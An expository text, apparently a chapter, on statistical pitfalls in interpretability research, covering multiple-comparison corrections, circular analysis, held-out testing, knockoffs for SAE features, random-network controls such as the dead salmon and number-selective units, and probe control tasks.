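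How much A gains depends on how many units are real. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 have a true correlation of 0.25, and A accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is then about 0.24, and A's list will typically contain about 280 real units and 30 false ones. Bonferroni would find about 48 of the real units and almost never a false one. If only five units are real, however, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is nearly as strict as Bonferroni's. If no units are real, every discovery is false, and the procedure guarantees only that at least 90% of searches will report nothing.

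The false discovery rate is also an average over many searches, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be much higher. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. When units come in groups of 100 copies, a false discovery in one copy is repeated in the other 99, so many lists may contain no false discoveries while a few are mostly false.

*Reproducible exploratory analysis*, the teaching unit on rat neurons and stock prices, applies both corrections to its 20,000 pairs. Of the 1,104 pairs with *p* below 0.05, none remains significant after the Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure recovers some pairs, and these involve the rat's position and direction, as decades of research would predict. The example shows how much a strict correction can miss. However, the lesson tries no correction, then Bonferroni, then Benjamini-Hochberg, using whether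 the results make sense to assess each one. This approach is risky for a researcher looking for planning units, who has no known answer to check against and would add another hidden choice by picking the correction after seeing the results.

### Why selected units look too good

If a unit's score remains significant after correction, the correlation is probably real, but the score is probably too high. A unit with a true correlation of 0.25 passes A's threshold only when its score exceeds 0.34, and its passing scores average 0.36. A would report that planning accounts for 13% of the variance in the unit's activation, when the true figure is 6%. B's threshold is much lower, so B's significant scores for the same unit average 0.26.

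Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call an analysis circular when its assumptions distort its results. The most common form is "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to measure it. The selection favours units whose noise happens to fit the hypothesis, and the measurement then includes that noise.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found the problem after noticing correlations that seemed impossibly high. Many brain-imaging studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between people's brain activity and traits such as proneness to anxiety. Measurement error limits how high such a correlation should be. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of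 the two measures' reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is roughly the correlation between two repetitions of it. If the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.7 for the scan, even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.75.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had obtained their figures and got answers for 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the trait with activity in every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue), kept the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. To show what this can produce, Vul and colleagues correlated the temperature at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks that passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature.

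Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed the combination of small samples and strict corrections. The two explanations are compatible. With only 20 prompts, a unit in A's search would need a score above 0.8 to pass the Bonferroni-corrected threshold, whatever its true correlation. With so little data, a strict threshold tends to select scores that chance has inflated, and measuring the effect on the same data keeps that inflation in the reported figure. Correcting for the number of tests therefore doesn't make the reported effect size more credible, and with small samples it makes the exaggeration worse.

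Combining the selected units makes the error larger. Suppose A takes the roughly 2,500 units that pass the uncorrected 0.05 threshold in a network with no planning units, puts them on a common scale, flips the sign of those with negative scores and averages them. If the units are independent, this average will have a correlation of about 0.99 with the planning label. Each unit correlates slightly with the label by chance, and averaging preserves that correlation while the rest of the units' activity cancels out. The expected correlation on new prompts is zero.

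Kriegeskorte and colleagues produced a similar effect with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently to any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the task and the category of object with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

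They divided the data too late, after using the test half to select the voxels. When they selected the voxels without that half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant. The original analysis had therefore exaggerated the category result and produced a spurious task result, and the two had looked equally reliable.

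They also found in a simulation that controlling the family-wise error rate during selection did not prevent the problem. The simulated region responded equally to two conditions and not at all to two others. They located it by comparing one condition from each pair, then used the same data to compare the two conditions that activated it. This second comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected five. Similarly, units selected because they respond more to rhymes than to plain prose will seem to respond more to rhymes than to other kinds of planning, even if they respond equally to both.

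Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim in some of these papers, so they did not conclude that all 57 were wrong.

### Testing on prompts the search never used

Held-out data are inputs that a researcher keeps out of the search and uses only to test what it selected. After finding a unit with a score of 0.30, A can write 200 new prompts and score only that unit on them. If the first score was due to chance alone, the expected new score is zero, and A's risk of a false positive is 5%, the same as B's. If the unit has a true correlation of 0.25, the new score is about as likely to fall above that value as below it, so A should report the new score whether or not it is significant.

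The test is valid however A conducted the search, so A can try all 60 versions of the analysis, look at plots and follow hunches without counting any of them. However, holding out prompts for the test loses some power. Suppose A selects the top 20 units on the first 200 prompts and tests them on 200 new ones with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. The real unit has a 52% chance of reaching the shortlist and then a 71% chance of passing, or 37% overall. A single corrected scan of all 400 prompts would detect it 58% of the time. Splitting the original 200 prompts into halves lowers the chance to about 5%. So if A can state the whole search as a fixed procedure, a corrected scan of all the data is more likely to detect a real unit. Held-out prompts are better when the search involved judgement, or when A needs to know how strong the association is.

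Cross-validation is a compromise that uses the data more fully. The researcher divides the prompts into, say, ten parts, searches nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the researcher must redo the selection from scratch in every round. Different rounds may then select different units, in which case the result shows how well the search procedure works but does not validate any particular unit.

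Held-out prompts protect against selection bias only if they aren't used in the selection. If A's unit fails and A picks another and tests it on the same held-out prompts, those prompts have become part of the search. After 14 such attempts with unrelated units, the chance that at least one has passed is about 50%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore allow any amount of exploration in one half of the data, as long as researchers don't repeat the cycle of exploration and confirmation with any part of the other half. A can either correct for the number of attempts or write new prompts for each one.

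Near-duplicate prompts invalidate the held-out test even on its first use. Suppose each held-out prompt rewords one from the search, and a unit's activations on the two versions correlate at 0.9. A unit that scored 0.30 by luck in the search will score about 0.27 on the held-out set, with a p-value of about 0.0001, because it is responding to the same incidental features of subject and wording.

Rewordings within the test set also make the result look more certain than it is. Lazic (2010) describes this error of treating related observations as independent in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. If B tests an unrelated unit on 200 prompts in four versions each, with the same correlation of 0.9 between versions, the 800 texts carry only as much information as about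 216 independent ones. Treating all 800 as independent raises B's risk of a false positive from 5% to about 31%. To avoid both errors, a researcher can keep all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split and average a unit's activations over them before scoring the unit.

### Knockoffs for SAE features

SAE features often overlap in what they respond to, which makes it hard to tell which of them matter. To find the ones that do, Enkhbayar used knockoffs, a statistical method for controlling the false discovery rate among related variables.

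For each feature, the researcher generates a decoy, or knockoff, with one artificial activation per input. The decoys correlate with one another as the real features do, and each decoy correlates with every other real feature as its original does. The researcher generates the decoys without using the labels, so they cannot contain information about the labels that the real features lack.

The researcher then trains one model to predict the label from all the features and decoys together. A feature's score, *W*, is the size of its weight in this model minus the size of its decoy's weight. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its decoy are interchangeable, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The researcher selects every feature with a score of at least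 *t*, where *t* is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*) ≤ *q*

Enkhbayar ran a small language model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more inputs than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had scores at or below −0.158.

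Choosing the 512 features by overall activity, without using the labels, avoided favouring features that happened to fit them. But it left out the dictionary's other 32,256 features, including any that respond rarely but strongly to sentiment. With 200 prompts and 50,000 units, researcher A would have to discard almost all the units before using the method.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow. A feature can miss the threshold because the test lacked power, as A's real unit does in nine searches out of ten. A feature that correlates strongly with sentiment can also miss it because another feature carries the same information, since knockoffs test whether a feature improves the prediction when the model already has all the others. He also suggests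 that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false, but a 10% false discovery rate limits only the average proportion of false selections over many repetitions.

He also cites the gap between the selected and rejected features as evidence that the method works. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average magnitude of the rejected features' scores, and the two averages were 1.79 standard deviations apart. This is circular, because he selected the features for their high scores. If the scores were random draws from a normal distribution and he had taken the top quarter, the ratio would still be about 2 and the gap about 2.7 standard deviations, larger than the gap he found. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is also weak evidence, because he measured it on the sentences used to train the classifier.

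The guarantee depends on how closely the decoys imitate the features. The paper claims to make no assumption of normality, but it generates the decoys from a normal distribution with the features' estimated correlations. SAE features are not normally distributed, since they are zero on many inputs. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences. Its decoy would hardly ever be exactly zero, so the two are not interchangeable even if the feature is useless. The true false discovery rate could therefore be above or below 10%. To measure it, one could invent labels that depend on a few known features and count how many others the method selects.

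Even perfect decoys would establish only that a feature is associated with the label. Enkhbayar describes the selected features as "genuine computational patterns" in places, but acknowledges elsewhere that association does not imply a causal role. The labels came from the data set, and Pythia-70M did not have to classify the reviews. A feature that responds to the word "dull" would help predict the labels even if the network made no use of sentiment.

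## Comparing the result with networks that lack the function

Suppose researcher A finds a unit whose result remains significant after correction for all 50,000 tests, and the unit scores well again on 200 new prompts. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the unit may only be responding to the word "rhyme", if that word appears only in the planning prompts. A network that cannot plan may contain many such units, and no statistical correction will rule them out, because their correlation with the planning prompts is real.

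To check for this, A can run the same analysis on a network that A knows to lack the function, such as one with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of false discovery that this comparison can expose. In the easy kind, correcting for multiple comparisons removes the match. In the harder kind, the match is strong compared with chance but no stronger than in a randomised network.

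### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The photographs came in ten-second blocks, each followed by 12 seconds of rest. For every voxel, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They required a p-value below 0.001 and a cluster of at least three voxels, which many researchers at the time considered strict enough without correcting for multiple comparisons. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

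A threshold of 0.001 should let through about eight of 8,064 voxels by chance. The sixteen that passed are not surprising, because the standard processing had blurred each voxel with its neighbours, and false positives among related tests occur in clusters. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis twice, limiting first the false discovery rate and then the family-wise error rate. No voxels passed either time, even with the limits relaxed to 25%.

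The experiment was persuasive because everyone knew the right answer in advance. In a living volunteer, the same 16 voxels might have been reported as a finding about empathy. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted how often researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. About a quarter of the relevant brain-imaging articles that *NeuroImage* published in 2008 (67 of 260) reported no correction, and at one conference poster session only nine of 42 presenters had used one.

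Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to remove the false positives in the salmon study because the signal from a dead fish has no systematic relation to the photographs it is shown. The activations of a neural network with random weights, however, depend entirely on the input.

### Why random layers preserve information

Suppose each of a layer's 1,000 units adds up the input values using its own random weights. When two inputs differ, each unit's response changes by a random weighted sum of the differences. These changes vary from unit to unit, but together they reflect how far apart the inputs are. Apart from a fixed scale factor, the squared distance between the two sets of activations matches the squared distance between the inputs, with a typical error of about 4% (about √(2/*m*) for *m* units). A probe that could separate two groups of inputs can therefore usually still separate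 them after the random layer. Setting negative sums to zero, as many networks do, distorts the distances without erasing them, although a long stack of random layers does gradually lose information.

Single units can also correlate with a property of the input. Suppose every planning prompt in the example contains the word "rhyme" and no other prompt does. Suppose also that each prompt reaches the layer as 100 independent properties of equal strength, one of which is the presence of that word. A random unit's correlation with this property will typically be about 0.1, positive or negative, but a few of the 50,000 units will have much higher correlations. If A scans this random network with the 200 prompts, about 240 units will pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.34, and the highest correlation will be about 0.49.

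Part of that best score is luck, so the unit will score only about 0.34 on 200 new prompts. But a score of 0.34 in a single test has a p-value of about one in a million, so the unit still passes easily. Using more prompts doesn't reveal the mistake either. With 2,000 prompts, the best score from chance alone falls to 0.10, while the best unit in this random network still scores about 0.42. A's "planning unit" is therefore repeatable, even though the network cannot write a sentence.

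Researchers can make the same mistake with SAE features. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A random transformer still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "dull", and a researcher who looks at the inputs that activate it can easily name it.

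### Place cells in networks that never navigate

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, used random networks to question the significance of some of the best-known cells in neuroscience. These included place cells, head-direction cells, which are active when an animal faces a particular way, and border cells, which are active when it is near a wall. Luo and colleagues looked for similar units in object-recognition networks that had not been trained to navigate. They built a virtual room and took 24 views in different directions from each of 289 locations. They then fed the resulting 6,936 images to networks of three designs, each in a trained and an untrained version.

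They then fitted linear probes on the views from 30% of the locations and tested them on the rest. The probes predicted location, heading and distance to the nearest wall far better than guessing, even in the untrained networks. Many units also met published criteria for place, head-direction or border cells, and a large share responded to both place and direction. When Luo and colleagues excluded the units that scored highest on these criteria and refitted the probes, accuracy hardly changed, and excluding the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect. Accuracy fell more when they excluded the units with the largest weights in the probes, but the remaining units still carried some information about location.

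The probes succeed because views from neighbouring spots look more alike than views from opposite corners. The images therefore contain information about location before any network processes them, and random layers preserve it. The exclusions show that this information is spread over many units, but they show little about what place cells do for an animal, because these networks do not navigate.

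eLife published three reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* and rated its findings "important" but the direct evidence for its conclusion "incomplete". One reviewer suspected that the walls of the virtual room had distinctive patterns that simple visual filters could exploit, and pointed out that rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark. Another asked about grid cells, which the analysis did not include.

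The third reviewer made the most damaging objection, that the units did not closely resemble the real cells. Most of them depended on heading, so a "border" unit might detect only one wall from one angle. When experimenters move a visual landmark, the preferred directions of a rat's head-direction cells all rotate together, including those that face away from the landmark. Independent visual detectors would not do this. The reviewer added that Luo and colleagues would have to show that recordings from brains are no better than the control, not just that a control exists.

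In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said that the reviewers had mistaken a null hypothesis for a model of the brain. They wrote that they never meant their networks to reproduce every finding about spatial cells, and that researchers should rule out such simple explanations before concluding that a cell type has a special role. They promised further experiments with blurred images and other rooms, but in August 2026 eLife still listed the paper as not revised.

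The study establishes that the criteria are too weak to identify a system for navigation, since random networks contain units that meet them. Its title makes the stronger claim that cell types are superfluous in spatial cognition. Supporting that claim would require the comparison with brain data that the third reviewer asked for.

Jonas and Kording had raised a similar problem in 2017 using the 6502 microprocessor, an early home computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip while it ran three video games and analysed its transistors as if they were neurons. Some transistors' activity tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness. Removing certain transistors stopped only one of the games, such as *Donkey Kong*, which might suggest that those transistors are specific to that game. These results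 were repeatable, but they gave a misleading picture of how the chip works.

### Number units before training

A dispute about number-selective units in neural networks shows how hard it can be to tell a chance match from a real but irrelevant one. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They then showed it 336 images of dots, seven for each combination of 16 numbers from 1 to 30 and three styles. The styles controlled for features such as the total area and density of the dots. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activation depended significantly on number (*p* < 0.01) but not on style or on the interaction between the two.

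Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge from these units' responses alone whether two images showed the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that a sense of number can emerge from learning to recognize objects.

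Such units do not require learning. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights within each layer of a trained image network and still found units tuned to number. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined 100 random networks and found an average of 250 face-selective units among the 43,264 in one layer. At their threshold of 0.001, chance would produce at most about 43, so most of these units, unlike the salmon's voxels, are not false positives.

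Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, found more number-selective units in a random network than in the trained one, 12.8% against 9.6%, using the same kind of test images. The random network's units also had response curves like those of monkey neurons. Jang and colleagues had treated number tuning without learning as a clue to how newborn animals can estimate quantities, but Zhang and Wu took it as proof that the analysis was faulty. They blamed the small number of images, and showed that the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2% with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80, while the share in the random network also fell rapidly.

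However, chance does not explain these figures. If no unit had any relation to number, about 1% would pass the test for number at the 0.01 level, whether the test used 336 images or 3,840. The share that Zhang and Wu measured fell from ten times this level to below it.

A better explanation is the requirement that style have no significant effect. With few images, the test misses weak effects, so units easily meet this requirement. With more images, it detects that nearly every unit responds to the size, density or shape of the dots as well as to their number, so those units no longer qualify. The original units were probably responding to something real that varies with number, such as the total length of the edges in the image.

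Tuning to a preferred number also needs no special mechanism. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* says that researchers have traced it, in both trained and untrained networks, to sums of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. For example, if one unit's activity equals the square root of the number of dots and another's falls by 1/8 with each added dot, their sum is highest at 16 dots. Nasr and colleagues had already considered this explanation and doubted it, because few units in the last three layers had activity that rose or fell steadily with number, and removing those units left the share of tuned units much the same.

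Counting selective units hides some differences between trained and untrained networks. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, confirmed that their network had number-selective units before training. But these units mostly preferred numbers at the ends of the range, while monkey neurons cover the middle more evenly. The untrained units' average responses were also more variable than those after training. Training therefore made the units more like neurons, even if it did not create number selectivity.

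The count is also a poor guide to whether a network can recognise number. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, trained one network on objects, another on number and a third on both, then tested them on 16,000 images of everyday objects. The network trained on number could classify the number of objects, even when the objects were unfamiliar, although only 19 of its 37,632 units met the criterion. The network trained on objects had more such units, 147, but classified number poorly.

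Zhang and Wu had also trained a network on number, and about 60% of its units remained selective with 100 dot images per combination. That is more than a thousand times the share that Brandes and colleagues found. However, the two studies used very different images, and a unit whose response doesn't depend on the style of dots may still respond differently to bottles and donuts.

### Rerunning the search on random networks

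The third eLife reviewer wanted evidence that a result is better or worse than the control, and Méloux and colleagues describe a test that measures this. The researcher first chooses a number that expresses how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy or, for researcher A, the best score in the whole search. The researcher computes it for the trained network, then randomises the network, repeats the entire analysis and computes it again. After doing this for *B* randomised networks, the p-value is

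*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that fit at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were no different from the randomised networks, it would be equally likely to take any rank among all *B* + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100. Researcher A needs no further correction for the 50,000 units, because every randomised network has the same number of chances to produce a high score.

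In the example where every planning prompt contains "rhyme", the best score in a random network usually lies between 0.46 and 0.54. Suppose the best unit in A's trained network scores 0.52, far above the threshold of 0.34 from shuffled labels. But about 14 of 100 random networks would score at least as high, so *p* is 15/101, or about 0.15.

This result would give A a reason to check the prompts. If A rewrites the second set to include the word "rhyme" as well, for instance by asking for lines that do not rhyme, the best score in random networks should fall back towards the chance level of 0.30. The word "not" would then distinguish the two sets, so A would have to run the random networks again to see whether they respond to that word instead.

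Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three properties that probes can read from language models, using 100 randomised networks for each. For the first, sentiment, they averaged the activations of the language model BERT over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe at every layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on randomised versions of BERT, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Probes on the randomised versions probably did well because the averaged activations still carry rough information about which words a sentence contained, and a probe can learn that "dull" goes with bad reviews.

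The second property was the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random versions, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. The test measures what the trained network adds, and random layers already preserve much of this information because it is available from the identity of the word, as with "the", which is always an article.

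For the third property, they repeated an experiment on Pythia-160m in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates the probe accounts for. They randomised the layers but kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and in the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

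This is strong evidence that Pythia's trained layers do something with location that random layers do not. It leaves open how much the model learned about geography, because the embeddings were also trained. A token that often appears in the names of French towns could easily acquire an embedding that suggests France. A version with random embeddings would show how much of the 0.45 came from training and how much from the spelling of the names. The advantage of twenty-five standard deviations does not necessarily mean a large difference in *R*², because random networks vary little among themselves.

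### Choosing a control

Each way of randomising an analysis removes some things and keeps others, so different controls answer different questions.

| Control | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could a search this large find such a match if the labels and activations were unrelated? |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Could the match arise without any training? |
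| Trained weights in random order | The architecture, the inputs and the range of weights in each layer | Does the match depend on how training arranged the weights? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | Do the later layers add anything? |
| Rotated activations | The distances between inputs within a layer | Is the match special to single units, or would other directions do as well? |
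| Partly trained network | The early stages of learning | Did the match appear before the network acquired the ability? |
| Network trained on another task | General effects of training | Would training on something else produce the match too? |

A rotation replaces a layer's units with the same number of random directions at right angles to one another. This loses no information, so an ordinary linear probe can do exactly as well as before. The control is therefore useful for testing claims about single units, but not for testing probes. If the best of 50,000 random directions typically matches planning as well as A's best unit does, the layer may well carry information about planning, but A has no reason to call that unit a planning unit.

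Tests that shuffle labels and tests that randomise weights are easy to confuse because both produce a p-value from many repetitions. Shuffling breaks every connection between the labels and the prompts, including irrelevant ones. A unit that responds to the word "rhyme" will therefore pass, because no shuffled set of labels matches where the word appears. Randomising the weights keeps that connection, so to pass, the unit in the trained network has to score higher than similar units in the random networks.

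Most of these controls need little computation. Running 200 prompts through 100 random networks takes 20,000 passes, which is tiny compared with training a language model. Méloux and colleagues add that a rotation takes no more computation than a single pass. Networks trained on another task require more if nobody has already trained a suitable one, and it can be difficult to be sure that they lack the function. A network that learns to recognise objects might also learn something about quantity, because photographs of some objects, such as grapes, usually show several of them.

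### When the random network matches too

A match in a random network shows that this analysis would have given the same result without the function, but the trained network may still have the function. BERT may represent sentiment in a way that a probe on averaged activations misses. In the example with "rhyme" in every planning prompt, the trained network might contain a real planning unit with a correlation of 0.25. The best units in the random networks score 0.49, so this unit would have almost no chance of standing out, and A would get a high p-value whether or not the unit existed.

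The comparison is also less informative when a property is easy to read from the input. If a probe on random networks identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy, a probe on a trained network can score at most five percentage points higher, however much grammar the network has learned. A harder test would use words whose part of speech depends on the sentence, such as "watch" or "light". A probe on random networks would be less accurate on these words, which would leave room for a larger difference between random and trained networks.

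A trained network might also use a pattern that existed before training. Jang and colleagues think number tuning that arises without learning could be the foundation of an animal's number sense. If so, the tuning would come from random wiring and still help the animal estimate quantities. Finding a pattern in a random network can refute the claim that training created it, but researchers have to intervene in the trained network's activity to find out whether the network uses the pattern.

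A's unit could pass the test with 100 random networks and still have nothing to do with planning. Training changes a network in many ways, and a language model will probably represent the word "rhyme" more clearly than any random network does. A closer control would be a language model of the same size trained on the same text with the words of each line in random order. It would learn which words occur together, including those that often occur with "rhyme", but it would gain nothing from choosing a line's last word in advance. A would have to train this model from scratch, whereas random networks need no training.

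## Searches over directions and circuits

So far researcher A has scored 50,000 candidate units one at a time. But the network may represent planning in many units at once, in which case A should look for a direction instead. Suppose one layer contains 4,096 units. A direction gives each of these a weight, which can be any number, so there are infinitely many candidate directions, and the Bonferroni threshold for testing them all would be zero.

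### A probe that fits any labels

A can find a direction by training a linear probe on the 200 prompts. Each prompt produces 4,096 activations, which define a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The probe places a flat boundary in this space and predicts planning for every point on one side of it. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many ways of labelling a set of points such a boundary can separate. For *n* points in *d* dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the number is

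2 × [*B*(0) + *B*(1) + … + *B*(*d* − 1)]

where *B*(*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* − 1. The points have to be in general position, which means that no group of *d* or fewer contains a point that is a weighted combination of the others.

There are 2ⁿ possible labellings. The share that the boundary can separate is therefore the same as the probability of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 200 prompts, this is 0.2% in 80 dimensions, 50% in 100 and 99.8% in 120. From 200 dimensions upwards it is 100%, because 199 tosses cannot produce more than 199 heads. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a university note, gives an approximation for large numbers:

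½ [1 + erf(*d*√(2/*n*) − √(*n*/2))]

The function erf rises from −1 to 1 and is practically 1 once its argument reaches 6. For A's layer, the argument is about 400.

Counting equations leads to the same conclusion. To reproduce the labels exactly, the 4,096 weights must satisfy 200 equations, one for each prompt. Because there are far more unknowns than equations, infinitely many directions fit perfectly.

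A's probe will classify all 200 prompts correctly, but it would do the same if A had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. In a permutation test, the probe also scores 100% with every shuffled set of labels, so the p-value is 1. A would need far more prompts before accuracy on the training prompts meant anything. The probe could still fit half of all random labellings of 8,192 prompts, which is twice the number of dimensions, but almost none of the random labellings of 9,000.

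Testing the probe on held-out prompts solves this problem much more easily. If the activations have no relation to planning, the probe will be right on about 100 of 200 held-out prompts, and it has only a 4% chance of being right on 113 or more. This test needs no correction for the infinite number of possible directions, because it is run on only one of them.

But a probe learns whatever predicts the label, including features already in the input. If every planning prompt contains the word "rhyme", a probe that combines all 4,096 units of a random layer may reach nearly 100% accuracy on held-out prompts by detecting that word.

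### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe that recognises each word and remembers its usual tag will do well even on new sentences, so high accuracy might show only that the probe had learned the task.

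To measure this, they invented a control task with the same inputs and the same 45 possible tags. They gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
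|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shuffling the tags of individual word occurrences would not have revealed this, because the shuffled tags follow no pattern and even a probe that could memorise a huge amount would fail on held-out sentences.

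Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to decode there.

Suppose Researcher A generated the 200 prompts from 20 sentence templates, ten that require planning and ten that do not, and the held-out prompts fill the same templates with new subjects. A probe could then succeed by recognising the templates. A could check for this with a control task that labels each template at random. The probe will probably do as well on the random labels as on the real ones, because Cover's result implies that a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of 20 points. If it does, A would know to hold out whole templates.

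*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The paper instead proposes control functions, which remove information from the activations and leave the labels unchanged. For example, one can replace each word's activations with numbers that depend only on the word, and measure how much information the surrounding sentence had added.

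*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. Its method trains a prompt that gets the language model itself to produce the tags. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on real ones. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, would therefore rank it as the worst of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The score on random tags is probably high because activations that identify words clearly make any tag easier to memorise, so the score depends on the network as well as the probe.

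Other researchers tried to measure a probe's complexity directly. One method counts the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, which penalises probes that need many examples to learn. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) review these attempts in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and conclude that researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

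Control tasks are still used, for example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes examine internal states from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can exploit position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by the probability that they rank a successful state above a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by a large average margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, the two models tested. Position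 cannot explain these margins, because shuffling labels within a position leaves its success rate unchanged.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong for a claim about cognition. If all of A's planning templates contain "rhyme", a simple probe may learn the real labels much more easily than random ones, because that one word is enough to predict them. The probe would then be highly selective without detecting any planning.

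### Directions that change the output

Researchers can also choose a direction for its effect on the network's behaviour, rather than only for what it predicts. To patch a direction, they run the network on two inputs and measure how far the activations extend along the direction in each run. They then change the value in one run to match the other, leaving everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. If the output changes accordingly, the direction seems to carry the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that this inference can fail.

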